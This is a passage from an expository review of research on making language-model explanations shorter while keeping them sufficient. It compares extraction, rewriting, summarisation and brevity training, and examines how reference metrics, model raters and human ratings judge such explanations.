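| Sentences selected by the model | 84.7 | 62.1 | 84.0 |

The sentences people selected are shorter than the full text and produce better predictions. This supports the claim that removing redundancy need not make predictions worse, and suggests that it can even help a predictor that handles extra text poorly. The gains may be inflated, though, because people selected the sentences to support an answer they already knew. For example, someone who marks only the praise in a film review reveals that the review is positive.

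Scores were 4.7 to 7 points lower with the model's selections than with the full text. Much of this loss seems to come from choosing the wrong sentences rather than from choosing only a few. When Paranjape and colleagues trained the selector with human selections for a quarter of the examples, the scores rose to 88.8 on FEVER and 66.4 on MultiRC, almost level with the full text. On film reviews, the score rose only to 85.4.

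*Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck, 2021) also measured how much certainty each additional piece of evidence provides, using a classifier on a census dataset with 11 features per person. Its measure is the probability that the classifier's decision stays the same if one fixes the selected features and draws the others from a model of the data. This probability averaged 0.88 with one feature, 0.95 with two, 0.98 with three and 0.99 with four. Guaranteeing the decision took 4.3 features on average, so going from 0.95 to certainty took about 2.3 features, slightly more than the two needed to reach 0.95. However, these figures start at one feature. If most people in the dataset get the same decision, the probability may already be high with no features, and the first feature may contribute less than it appears to.

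The slope depends on the task and on the method of selection, as results from Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, illustrate. They trained networks to select part of the input while making a prediction, with one penalty for selections that fail to preserve the prediction and another for large selections. Selecting everything would always preserve the prediction, so without the second penalty the network would have no reason to be brief. They compared their method with older ones that look for an extract after training:

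| Task | Method | Share of input selected | Prediction preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs | older (SIS) | 12.74% | 49.29% |
| Sentence pairs | Bassan and colleagues | 39% | 95.88% |
| Film reviews | older (SIS) | 22.57% | 97.89% |
| Film reviews | Bassan and colleagues | 28.96% | 98.05% |
| Handwritten digits | older (Anchors) | 8.98% | 97.51% |
| Handwritten digits | Bassan and colleagues | 1.42% | 99.28% |

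For sentence pairs, where the input is short and nearly every word may matter, the smaller extracts preserved barely half the predictions. For film reviews, the additional words made almost no difference. For handwritten digits, the smaller selection was also more sufficient, which is possible because the older method had selected many unnecessary pixels. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of size, since each method explains a differently trained network. The tests also differed: the one for digits slightly changed the unselected pixels, while those for text masked the unselected words.

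An extract can become shorter only by losing words, but the writer of a free-text explanation can replace several sentences of evidence with one general statement. A free-text explanation may therefore be shortened much further before it loses any support for the answer. However, the writer can get the general statement wrong, an error that someone who only selects words from the input can't make.

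## What shortening and rewriting do to explanations

The simplest way to shorten an explanation is to ask the model that wrote it for fewer words. Zahedzadeh and Bahrak tried this with seven language models on the 2,590 four-option science questions in ARC Challenge, in English and in a Persian translation. Each model answered a question, explained its answer, and then rewrote the explanation nine times, with word limits that cut the original length by 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%. The tightest limit for a 50-word explanation was therefore five words. Because this produced more than 360,000 explanations, they used fairly cheap models such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku. Qwen3 1.7B scored all the explanations.

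They conclude that explanations can often be much shorter and still be sufficient. The difficulty is that even the full explanations add little to the reported scores. Without any explanation, the scorer gave the correct answer an average probability of 80.71% in English and 72.82% in Persian. With the full explanations, the averages were:

| Model that wrote the explanation | English | Change from baseline | Persian | Change from baseline |
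|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.18% | +5.47 | 79.18% | +6.36 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 83.05% | +2.34 | 74.77% | +1.95 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 86.76% | +6.05 | 75.81% | +2.99 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 85.74% | +5.03 | 78.08% | +5.26 |
| Command R | 81.81% | +1.10 | 66.12% | −6.70 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 87.32% | +6.61 | 76.60% | +3.78 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 86.18% | +5.47 | 71.63% | −1.19 |

In English, a full explanation raises the score by only 1 to 7 percentage points. Deleting GPT-4o-mini's explanations would lower the score from 86.18% to 80.71%, so by this measure even an empty text preserves almost 94% of their sufficiency. A shortened explanation can therefore look sufficient without giving any evidence. In Persian, two models' explanations score below the baseline, which would mean that the scorer did better without them.

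More likely, something is wrong with the baselines. The Persian baseline is close to 73.9%, the highest value possible when the scorer is right only 47.85% of the time. The English baseline is possible but odd. The scorer's accuracy without explanations was 71.17%, so even if it was completely certain whenever it was right, it must have given the correct option an average probability of 33% when it was wrong. The scores with explanations look normal by comparison. For all seven models in both languages, the average probability is 3 to 4 points below accuracy, while without explanations it is about 10 points above accuracy in English and 25 above in Persian.

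If the true baselines were also 3 to 4 points below accuracy, the English baseline would be about 67% or 68%, and full explanations would add roughly 14 to 20 points instead of 1 to 7. The shorter explanations would then have a real gain to preserve.

Accuracy is probably the safer measure. At the 90% cut, accuracy in English stayed above 84% with explanations by GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, but fell below 75% with those by Llama 4 Scout and Mistral Small 3.1. Explanations by the first two models kept at least about two thirds of their original gain over 71.17%, while those by the other two kept at most about a fifth. This assumes all the accuracy figures describe the scorer. The paper's definition could also mean the accuracy of the model that wrote the explanation, but the steady gap between accuracy and average probability suggests both come from the scorer.

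Whether short explanations stay sufficient depends heavily on which model writes them. Zahedzadeh and Bahrak report that both measures generally fell as the limits tightened. They single out Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku for keeping sufficiency above 66% in Persian at the 90% cut. A score just above 66% would still be well below the reported score for no explanation.

The comparison between models has another weakness, because each limit is a percentage of the model's own original length. If one model starts with 200 words and another with 50, the 90% cut leaves the first with 20 words and the second with five. The first may then seem better at writing briefly only because it started out wordier. Giving every model the same limits, such as 10, 20 and 40 words, would be fairer.

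Masking also affects short texts more. Replacing "refrigerator" with a mask symbol in the five-word sentence "Milk belongs in the refrigerator" removes its whole point. This may cause some of the decline at the tightest limits.

In the same experiment, Zahedzadeh and Bahrak found that sufficiency could drop noticeably even when the embeddings of the shortened and original texts had a cosine similarity of 0.85 or more. Similarity to the original is therefore not enough to check a shortened text. For example, the full sentence about bacteria in Sam's milk could be shortened to "Bacteria multiply in fresh milk." The meaning is close, but the shorter sentence no longer compares the two temperatures, so it gives no reason to choose the refrigerator.

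### Rewriting a draft

A word limit doesn't tell a model what to leave out. Li and colleagues trained a separate system to take a poor draft and write a better explanation from it:

1. OPT-13B receives the question and its answer in a prompt that ends with "because", and writes a draft.
2. GPT-2 turns the draft into 12 vectors (lists of numbers), and a trained layer converts these into noisier vectors that retain less of the draft.
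3. During training, a copy of GPT-2 tries to predict the question and answer from the noisy vectors.
4. Another copy of GPT-2 writes a new explanation. It has access to the noisy vectors, the draft, the question and the answer.

Training minimises this loss:

loss = β · I(draft; vectors) − I(vectors; question and answer) − log p(new explanation | vectors, draft, question and answer)

The first term of the training objective penalizes the system for retaining information from the draft, with a weight β of 0.0001. The second rewards it for retaining information that helps predict the question and answer. These two terms form the information bottleneck. The third rewards the system for reproducing a human-written explanation when given a deliberately damaged copy from MixExpl as the draft. MixExpl contains no data from ECQA or e-SNLI, the two datasets used for testing.

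The second term doesn't discourage copying the question, and MixExpl contains no copied context. If the system learns to avoid copying, it probably learns this from the human-written explanations it has to reproduce.

GPT-2 can also bypass the bottleneck, because in step 4 it can read the whole draft and recover anything the vectors have lost.

One might therefore expect the two information terms to make little difference, but they seem to matter. Li and colleagues trained one version without the second term and another without either. These are the results for ECQA, where the drafts had apparently passed a filter that chooses the best of eight:

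| Version | Average words | New word pairs | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered draft, not rewritten | 27.22 | 61.44% | 85.35 |
| Rewritten by the full system | 16.59 | 61.60% | 85.86 |
| Rewritten without the second term | 20.07 | 54.52% | 84.47 |
| Rewritten without either term | 23.17 | 50.76% | 84.44 |

BERTScore measures how close an explanation is in meaning to a human-written one. Rewriting without the information terms made the drafts about four words shorter but worse on the other two measures. Surprisingly, the term meant to preserve information also shortened the explanations, from 20 words to under 17. Perhaps the vectors help keep GPT-2's output on topic, so it includes less irrelevant text.

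However, nobody rated the reduced versions for sufficiency, and Li and colleagues found that BERTScore obviously disagreed with people's ratings of sufficiency and conciseness. The ablation is decent evidence that the information terms shorten the text, but it can't establish that they produce better evidence for the answer.

### What raters thought of the rewrites

People rated the full system on scales from 1 to 3. The table also includes BottleSum, an older method that shortens the draft by selecting parts of it.

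| Dataset and method | Average words | New information | Sufficiency | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA, draft | 27.5 | 2.69 | 2.02 | 1.73 |
| ECQA, BottleSum | 16.3 | 2.26 | 1.57 | 1.75 |
| ECQA, rewritten draft | 15.5 | 2.76 | 2.17 | 2.59 |
| ECQA, filtered draft | 27.2 | 2.64 | 2.30 | 1.77 |
| ECQA, filtered and rewritten | 16.6 | 2.74 | 2.35 | 2.56 |
| e-SNLI, draft | 27.7 | 2.72 | 1.85 | 1.23 |
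| e-SNLI, BottleSum | 18.8 | 2.26 | 1.51 | 1.37 |
| e-SNLI, rewritten draft | 13.8 | 2.84 | 2.09 | 2.22 |
| e-SNLI, filtered draft | 13.0 | 2.61 | 1.83 | 1.30 |
| e-SNLI, filtered and rewritten | 15.3 | 2.66 | 1.97 | 2.14 |

Rewriting mainly improved conciseness. On ECQA, conciseness rose from 1.73 to 2.59, almost matching the 2.60 for human-written explanations. Sufficiency rose only from 2.02 to 2.17, still far below the human score of 2.83. The sufficiency gain is also hard to interpret because, if copying the question scores 1 and a wrong explanation scores 2, replacing copies with wrong explanations in 15 of every 100 cases would raise the average by the same 0.15.

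Choosing a better draft improved sufficiency on ECQA more than rewriting did. The filter alone raised it from 2.02 to 2.30, and rewriting the chosen drafts added 0.05. New information fell from 2.69 to 2.64, although a similar filter had raised it sharply for GPT-3 in the study by Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues. On e-SNLI, the filter didn't improve sufficiency, perhaps because few of OPT-13B's eight drafts were any good.

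The comparison with BottleSum is the best evidence here that rewriting drafts works better than cutting words from them. On ECQA, both methods shortened the drafts to about 16 words. Raters found BottleSum's extracts hardly more concise than the drafts and much less sufficient. The extracts were also mostly ungrammatical, which may have lowered their other ratings.

Length was again a poor guide to conciseness on e-SNLI. The filtered drafts averaged 13.0 words but scored 1.30 for conciseness. Rewriting made them about two words longer and raised the score to 2.14.

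In a separate test, three people saw a draft and its rewritten version and chose the one that better explained the answer:

| Dataset | Preferred the rewritten version | No preference | Preferred the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| e-SNLI | 66% | 27% | 7% |

That is a clear preference, although the percentages seem to come from a fairly small sample (before rounding, they would fit 54 inputs per dataset). But the raters gave one overall verdict, and the rewritten versions differed most from the drafts in conciseness, so the raters may have preferred them mainly for that reason.

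All these scores are for explanations by old models. OPT-13B dates from 2022, and many of its drafts are so poor that almost any editing would help. Li and colleagues also rewrote GPT-3's explanations for 100 ECQA questions. The originals scored 2.58 for sufficiency and 2.33 for conciseness, and the rewritten versions scored 2.70 and 2.79. The score for new information stayed at 2.83. Using GPT-3 instead of OPT-13B to write the draft improved sufficiency by 0.56, while rewriting GPT-3's draft improved it by 0.12. But GPT-3's prompt included between 8 and 24 human-written examples and OPT-13B's had none, so the 0.56 gain can't be attributed to the larger model alone.

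### Mistakes that rewriting adds

The system can ruin a draft that needed only a cut. In one e-SNLI input, the premise describes a woman in a brown jacket and jeans who kneels on a brick road to take a photograph, the hypothesis is that she is outside, and the label is entailment. OPT-13B's draft begins "She is kneeling on the road" and then copies the premise. Deleting the copied sentence would have left a good explanation. The system instead rewrote the draft as "She is standing outside. She is wearing a black jacket and black pants," which gets her posture and the color of her jacket wrong.

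This version is shorter than the draft, but it gets her posture, jacket and trousers wrong. Worse, it leaves out the road, which was the evidence that she is outside, and restates the hypothesis instead. The two clothing mistakes would matter to anyone who reads the explanation as a description of the scene, though not much to someone who only wants to know whether the answer follows.

Another rewritten text adds a plausible but made-up detail. The premise is about a Latin celebration that has drawn many visitors to a city, but the filtered draft described the city as devoid of people, the very claim the explanation was meant to rebut. The new version corrects this contradiction, and Li and colleagues describe it as factual, but it has people gathering at "the city's main square", and the premise doesn't mention a square.

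The system can also keep a falsehood while removing the padding around it. OPT-13B's explanation of why someone might call a bazaar a festival began with the false statement that it celebrates the end of the harvest. The system removed the remark about Arabic and the repeated definition but kept that statement.

Rewriting both improves and damages GPT-3's explanation about the risks of baseball. The new version drops the denials that errors, happiness and fun are risks. It also replaces the false claim that sore muscles are not a risk with "Sore muscles are a risk in baseball", which is correct but doesn't help explain why the answer is injury. The explanation still begins by restating the question.

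The system sometimes cuts the right text. In the explanation about a first performance, it removed OPT-13B's off-topic question and kept the useful sentence about fearing the audience's opinion.

Rewriting raised the average factuality rating from 2.66 to 2.79 on ECQA and from 2.21 to 2.57 on e-SNLI, so the system seems to remove more errors than it adds. A developer who uses such a system should still check each new claim against the input, because a false one is easy to miss in a fluent sentence. Current models write much better than GPT-2 and would probably make fewer mistakes like the black jacket, but we can't tell how many from these old results.

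### Summaries instead of extracts

*Summarize-then-Answer* (Inoue, Trivedi and colleagues, 2021) compares rewriting and extraction more directly, using HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require facts from two paragraphs. In one example, an extract includes "His film roles" but doesn't identify the actor. It also describes a film as a "2007 British-American fantasy adventure", which isn't needed for the answer. A summary such as "Charlie Rowe plays Billy Costa in The Golden Compass" is short and makes sense by itself.

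The first comparison used explanations prepared by people. Crowdworkers read only the question and an explanation, judged whether the explanation gave enough information, and answered the question themselves. If a worker's answer was wrong, the explanation counted as insufficient for that worker. This helps prevent workers from approving an explanation just because it sounds convincing.

| Explanation | Share of the paragraphs' length | Judged sufficient |
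|---|---|---|
| Sentences selected by people | about 23% | 72% |
| Summaries written by people | about 9% | 90% |

The summaries were less than half as long as the extracts and were sufficient more often. All of the insufficient extracts that Inoue and colleagues inspected contained the answer, but readers needed information from outside the extract to understand them, such as who a pronoun referred to. In such cases, a writer can improve sufficiency and conciseness at the same time, because replacing "his" with a name adds almost no length.

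They then trained a system to write the summaries itself. One model summarises the paragraphs, and a second answers the question from the summary alone. The summariser first learns from news summaries and 2,379 human-written explanations, and then by trial and error from a reward. The reward is the geometric mean of several scores:

reward = (r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ)^(1/n)

Some scores reward compression and new wording, others reward relevance and grammatical sentences, and others depend on whether the second model answers correctly and whether the summary contains the correct answer. The scores are multiplied, so a zero on any of them makes the whole reward zero, as when a very short summary leads to a wrong answer.

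Rewarding a summary for containing the answer makes more sense in this design, where the second model has to find the answer in the summary, than it would if the task were to explain a given answer. The reward would then be a bad idea because it encourages answer leakage.

| System | Share of the paragraphs' length | Judged sufficient | Answer score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selects sentences | about 24% | 70.0% | 69.4 |
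| Writes summaries, no trial and error | about 9% | 71.5% | 65.6 |
| Writes summaries, with trial and error | about 8% | 72.5% | 67.6 |

The summaries were about a third as long and about equally sufficient. Sufficiency rose from 70.0% to 72.5%, a difference of only five explanations out of 200 per system, and agreement among the workers was low (Krippendorff's alpha 0.298). The evidence that summaries are also more sufficient comes from the ones written by people.

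The answer score fell slightly. Inoue and colleagues suspect that the second model had used superficial clues in the longer extracts to guess answers without following the argument. It answered correctly from 27 insufficient extracts but only 17 insufficient summaries. If they are right, a shorter explanation can score lower because it leaves out clues that no reader should rely on.

They also looked at 30 summaries that the workers had found insufficient:

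| Problem | Number |
|---|---|
| The answer is missing | 13 |
| Some other detail is missing, such as the type of a person or thing | 8 |
| The fact that connects two statements is missing | 3 |
| A fact is made up | 1 |
| The dataset or the workers were wrong | 5 |

Omissions were much more common than inventions, and the only invented fact was the year 1996 for a board game that came out in 1987. This is reassuring compared with the black jacket, but the workers never saw the paragraphs, so a summary with an invented fact could still have led them to the correct answer. It would then have counted as sufficient and wouldn't appear among these 30.

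A small number of human-written examples increased the share of the system's explanations that were sufficient, from 55% with no examples to 66% with 298. Each percentage is based on 100 explanations, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

### Prompting newer models for brevity

Greater capability alone doesn't seem to make models brief. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) tested chatbots on prompts that need only a short answer. Many still added context, qualifiers or restatements, and newer models weren't reliably briefer than older ones.

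Training on people's preferences may be part of the reason. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026), longer explanations of recommendations tended to get higher ratings. The Spearman correlation between length and rating was 0.458 for people and 0.506 for language models. Training a model on such ratings would reward it for writing more. The longer explanations may have contained more information, so the correlation doesn't show that people like padding. The raters who compared OPT-13B's drafts with the rewritten versions clearly preferred the shorter texts.

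*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) found no clear relationship between the length of explanations given as examples in a model's prompt and their usefulness to the model. Models' explanations of their own answers were often the longest, but generally didn't work better than those by people or other models.

Asking for brevity can even make answers more accurate, according to Hakim (2026) in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*. Hakim tested 31 models on 1,485 problems and found 115 on which small models did better than large ones. Seven of the models then answered these problems again with a limit of 50 words for mathematics and 10 words for reading comprehension. The large models' accuracy rose 26.3 points, from 40.2% to 66.5%, while the small models' accuracy fell 3.1 points from 84.4%. The large models' median response length fell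 from 197 tokens to 78.

Hakim concludes that large models make mistakes because they write too much. This may be true, but the experiment probably exaggerates the benefit of shorter answers. It used only problems on which large models had done badly, so scores had much more room to rise than to fall, and almost any change to the prompt might have helped. It would have been useful to test a reworded prompt that didn't ask for shorter answers, and to include the other 1,370 problems.

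The benefit also depended on the task. On school mathematics, the large models went from 13.1 points behind the small ones to 7.7 points ahead. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about passages, the gap grew slightly, from 23.5 to 24.3 points. Hakim attributes this to the need to combine information from several sentences. The 10-word limit could be another reason, since it leaves room for little more than the answer. Accuracy fell for both large and small models when they had to give only an answer, so some of the text was useful.

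### Training for brevity

Another approach is to remove redundant sentences from the examples that a model learns from. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Verbosity-Aware Rationale Reduction*, did this with a version of the deletion test. While training a model to write reasoning followed by an answer, they calculated for each sentence

verbosity = log [ p(answer | all sentences except this one) / p(answer | all sentences) ]

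The method drops a sentence from later training if its verbosity is zero or higher, meaning that deleting it doesn't make the answer less likely. For example, if deleting a sentence raises the answer's probability from 70% to 75%, its verbosity is positive, so the method drops it. A stricter version also checks that the deletion doesn't help wrong answers more than the correct one.

They start with the first sentence because early sentences mattered least in a pilot study with Mistral 7B. This may be because reasoning often opens by restating the problem.

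On five datasets of mathematics and general-knowledge questions, the stricter version improved performance by an average of 7.71% over training on the full reasoning, and the models wrote about 19% fewer tokens. An older method that removed a fixed number of tokens on a schedule, without checking whether they were useful, lowered performance by 21.98%. This is good evidence that what is cut matters more than how much.

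Deleting a sentence and keeping everything after it can be misleading because the later sentences may depend on it. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, therefore replace a step and have a model write a new continuation from that point. They repeat this several times and remove the original step as unnecessary if most of the new continuations still succeed.

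| Questions | Tokens before | Tokens after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 113.8 | 26.6 | 90.0% | 97.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 109.2 | 90.4 | 69.7% | 74.5% |

The method removed 77% of the text for mathematics but only 17% for commonsense questions, so a developer can't apply a reduction that works for one task to another. The rise in accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because the method uses the correct answer to decide which steps to keep, and that answer wouldn't be available for a new question.

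A third approach rewards the model during training for being both correct and brief. A mild version of Massoli and colleagues' surprise-based penalty shortened DeepScaleR-1.5B's reasoning by about 24% and raised its average accuracy by 1.5 points. A method that trained the same model to hit a target length lowered its accuracy by 13.8 points on one set of competition problems. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) similarly rewards both accuracy and conciseness, and reports that this tends to reduce repetition and irrelevant elaboration.

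The reward has to depend on the explanation's content. *Self-Rewarded Reinforcement Learning for Better-Structured Medical Explanations in Small Language Models* (2026) uses a reward based on surface statistics, such as length, diversity and sentence structure. Such a reward can make an explanation tidier, but it would give the same reward to right and wrong advice if both were equally well structured. The method relies on the model's earlier training to keep the medical content correct.

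Even a reward for correct answers favors explanations that contain only what the model needs to answer correctly, which may be less than a reader needs. To train a model to write explanations that suit a reader, the reward would have to come from a scorer with about as much knowledge as that reader.

Explanations can also become shorter when nobody asks for brevity. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B to mention an inserted word or hint if and only if it had changed their answer. The reward was 1 when the explanation did this and 0 otherwise. For randomly inserted words, the phi-CCT, which measures how well mentions of the words match their influence on the answer, reached 0.536 for Llama and 0.404 for Qwen.

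The explanations became systematically shorter, particularly when they didn't mention the inserted word. This makes sense, since a shorter explanation is less likely to mention something that had no influence. The models didn't start copying more of the prompt, though that would have been an easy way to mention every influential word.

Cheah and colleagues warn that the shorter explanations may leave out context that people need to oversee a model. They didn't measure how plausible the explanations were or whether people preferred them, so it is unclear how much support for the answer the training removed. Running a scorer on the explanations from before and after training would be an easy way to find out.

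## Checking that the scores mean something

An automatic score is useful only if it correlates with something people care about. To check this, researchers can compare the score with human ratings of the same explanations, or give the explanations to readers and see whether the high-scoring ones help them more.

A score meant to judge individual explanations has to be tested by comparing individual explanations, not only by comparing averages for a few systems, as in REV's human study. Each criterion also needs its own comparison, because a score that tracks grammar may not measure evidence at all.

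### Similarity to a reference text

Researchers traditionally score an explanation by its similarity to one that a person wrote for the same question. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, counts the word sequences that the two texts share. BERTScore compares the embeddings of their words, so it can also recognise synonyms.

Li and colleagues grouped explanations of ECQA answers by BLEU and BERTScore and looked at how people had rated each group. Both scores matched people's ratings of grammar well, but clearly differed from their ratings of sufficiency and conciseness. BLEU was the worse match, and people approved of a noticeable share of the explanations with low BLEU scores.

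In the published averages, BottleSum's extracts had the second-highest BLEU score (which counts matching sequences of up to four words) among six systems, although people rated them lowest for sufficiency. The rewritten drafts had the lowest BLEU score, although people considered them the most concise.

BERTScore is a poor guide to individual explanations but does better on system averages. Across the six systems, its Spearman correlation is 0.94 with sufficiency and 0.60 with conciseness, compared with 0.31 and −0.26 for BLEU. It may therefore be good enough for a rough ranking of systems, but there are only six, and five of them started from text by the same model, OPT-13B.

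The basic problem is that a question can have many good explanations. Suppose the reference for Sam's milk is "Bacteria in fresh milk multiply quickly at room temperature and slowly at 4 °C." The explanation "Cold keeps dairy from spoiling" is reasonable but shares no words with the reference. Swapping "quickly" and "slowly" in the reference keeps all the right words but supports the wrong answer. BERTScore would probably recognise that the first explanation is related to the reference, but it would probably also give the swapped version a very high score.

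Adding more references helps with differences in wording, but an explanation can also make a different argument, such as one based on the label on the carton. Similarity scores also reward a system for imitating a dataset's habits. A GPT-2 model trained on ECQA's explanations got a BLEU score of 11.22, about three times the next-highest score, but people rated its sufficiency at 2.40, barely above the 2.35 for the best of the other systems.

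### Language models as raters

A language model can rate an explanation without a reference. Brassard and colleagues collected ACORN's human ratings to test how well this works. People rated each explanation on eight criteria, including new information (none, some, sufficient or ample) and unnecessary information (yes or no). The language models generally did best when given the human raters' guidelines word for word.

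The table gives results for GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The first two columns are Krippendorff's alpha, and the last is the Spearman correlation between the model's ratings and the majority vote of the five people who rated each explanation.

| Criterion | Agreement among people | Agreement with GPT-4o replacing one person | GPT-4o's correlation with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which answer it supports | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
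| Contrast between the answers | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Overall quality | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| New information | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| Factuality | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Unnecessary information | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.46 |

Replacing a person with GPT-4o hardly changed the agreement, and often raised it slightly. This is a weak test because five raters form ten pairs and the model belongs to only four of them, so most of the agreement is still between people. The last column shows a stricter test, where GPT-4o does much worse on unnecessary information than on anything else.

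Brassard and colleagues also tested whether a model could fill in when there were too few human raters. The majority vote of three people correlated with the original five-person vote at 0.89, while that of two people and a model reached 0.83. Adding a model to the three people slightly lowered the correlation. The test favours people, though, because the three had contributed to the five-person vote and the model had not. A fairer test would compare both groups' votes with those of five new people.

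They advise using language models during development and for filtering, and people for the final evaluation. This still seems sensible, although newer models may well do better than those they tested in 2023 and 2024.

A smaller model can also be a good rater if it has trained on human judgements of similar explanations. *Self-Rationalization in the Wild* (Yang, Glockner and colleagues, 2025) evaluated explanations for 19 datasets covering natural language inference, fact-checking, and finding made-up content in summaries. It compared four automatic scores with people's judgements of explanations from 13 models. One was the Acceptability score, from an 11-billion-parameter T5 model trained on human verdicts on explanations of inference problems. The other three came from language models built to evaluate text in general. The Acceptability score correlated best with people's judgements in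 all three areas.

This is good evidence that relevant training matters, but all three areas involve comparing a statement with a text. The result may not extend to commonsense questions, where the evidence often comes from outside the input. Yang and colleagues also used the acceptability model to choose training examples for some of their systems. Its scores would tend to favour those systems, so human ratings are the safer way to compare them with the rest. Because acceptability is a single number, a low score doesn't show whether the explanation lacks evidence or contains too much text.

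High agreement can be misleading too. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 language models as judges of chatbot answers. On one popular benchmark, the models' verdicts matched people's about 79–85% of the time, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.38–0.51. Correcting for chance can't explain the whole gap, since 85% agreement on two equally common verdicts would give a kappa of 0.70. The percentages also leave out pairs that people called a tie, which kappa presumably includes.

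Norman and colleagues also found that a consistent rater can be biased. Two models gave nearly the same verdicts each time but strongly favoured an answer for its position on the page. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on one benchmark and 20th on another, so good results on one may not transfer. A developer should therefore check a rater on the kind of explanation it will judge.

### Whether model raters reward length

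If a rater gives longer texts higher scores, a system can improve its score by padding its explanations. Older language models had this bias as raters, but the evidence on recent ones is mixed.

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested seven language models on 500 pairs of worked answers to mathematics and science questions. Both answers in each pair reached the correct result, but one was clearer. GPT-4-Turbo then padded one of them with relevant but redundant text. For example, it added "Thus, it can be firmly concluded that the pen costs exactly $1" to an answer that had already given the price. The table shows how padding changed the share of verdicts for the padded answer, in percentage points:

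| Judge | Weaker answer padded | Better answer padded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +13 | +9 |
| GPT-4o | +2 | −4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −4 | −19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −1 | −12 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −2 | −11 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −1 | −10 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −1 | −18 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding, but all five models from 2026 penalised it. These five chose the weaker answer only 2–6% of the time before padding, so that figure couldn't fall much further. The small effects in the first column therefore don't mean that they ignored padding on weaker answers.

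Lukassen and colleagues treat the penalty as a bias because they had told the judges to ignore length. For explanations, whether it is a bias depends on what the judge is asked to rate. Padding should lower the conciseness rating but leave the sufficiency rating unchanged, because it doesn't weaken the evidence. A model that gives only one overall verdict can't rate the two separately.

Slightly older models behave less uniformly. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) had five models compare 50 answers with versions about 2.8 times as long. The score is the share of verdicts for the longer version minus the share for the shorter one. It was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. The last two could be due to chance, since −0.12 is a difference of six verdicts. When the shorter version was a truncated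 answer, all five models correctly preferred the complete one at least 88% of the time.

Norman and colleagues reach a different conclusion for some of the same models. For all 21 judges they tested, including Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the correlation between the verdict and the difference in length between two answers was below 0.011. But they used ordinary answers, which differ in quality as well as length, and this could make a preference for length hard to see. Padding an answer is the better test because it changes the length and leaves most of the content the same.

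None of these studies had models rate single explanations, and Lukassen and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to judging whether an explanation helps a lay reader. Fortunately, it is easy to check a rater directly. Take about 100 explanations, make a small change to each, and see which ratings move. For the sentence about bacteria in Sam's milk, a good rater should respond like this:

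| Change | Sufficiency | New information | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add "So the milk should go in the refrigerator, which is where it belongs." | same | same | lower |
| Swap "quickly" and "slowly" | lower | same | same |
| Turn the sentence into a bullet point | same | same | same |

If the first change raises the sufficiency rating, the rater may be favoring length or giving credit for the restated answer. A version that repeats only the question can help show which. The bullet point matters because four of Soumik's five models strongly preferred answers with formatting such as headings and lists, even when the content was identical. Two people who judged 30 of the pairs chose the formatted version only 57% of the time.

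The unchanged explanations need a second rating as well, because some models give a different rating when asked about the same text again. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave a different verdict on 9% of the prompts when Lukassen and colleagues repeated one set of questions. If padding changes 18 of 100 ratings and repetition alone changes 4, about 14 of the changes are due to the padding.

Tone is worth testing in a similar way. When the better answer in a pair was rewritten in an emotional tone, the typical 2026 model's accuracy fell from 97% to 30%. One angry version begins "Seriously? Do I have to spell it out for you?", so the rewriting may also have made the answers less clear.

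### What readers can do with an explanation

Human ratings are themselves a substitute for something else, because people may approve of an explanation that doesn't help them. Kunz, Jirénius and colleagues (2022), in *Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility*, compared ratings with an explanation's usefulness to a classifier. They trained one GPT-2 model only to write explanations and another to predict the answer as well. BERT, a small language model often used for classification, then read each question, an answer option and the explanation, and judged whether the option was correct. For each dataset, three of the researchers rated explanations of 200 examples. These are the results for ECQA:

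| | Model that only explains | Model that also predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the label | 51.3% | 32.0% |
| Factually correct | 44.3% | 33.3% |
| Valid reasoning | 28.5% | 10.7% |
| New information | 12.6% | 21.1% |
| BERT's accuracy | 46.0% | 46.8% |

People found valid reasoning nearly three times as often in the first model's explanations as in the second's, yet BERT did equally well with either set. Without any explanation, its accuracy was 33.8%. On e-SNLI, BERT did best without generated explanations, with 89.8% accuracy compared with about 86.5% when it had them.

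Kunz and colleagues suspect that even false additions gave BERT useful context. In one example, the question is how an archaeologist felt when he saw artifacts he knew were fake, and the wrong option is "painful memories". The first model sensibly wrote that painful memories are not a feeling. The second wrote something nonsensical about a person who fears embarrassment, but this might still have suggested a more plausible answer.

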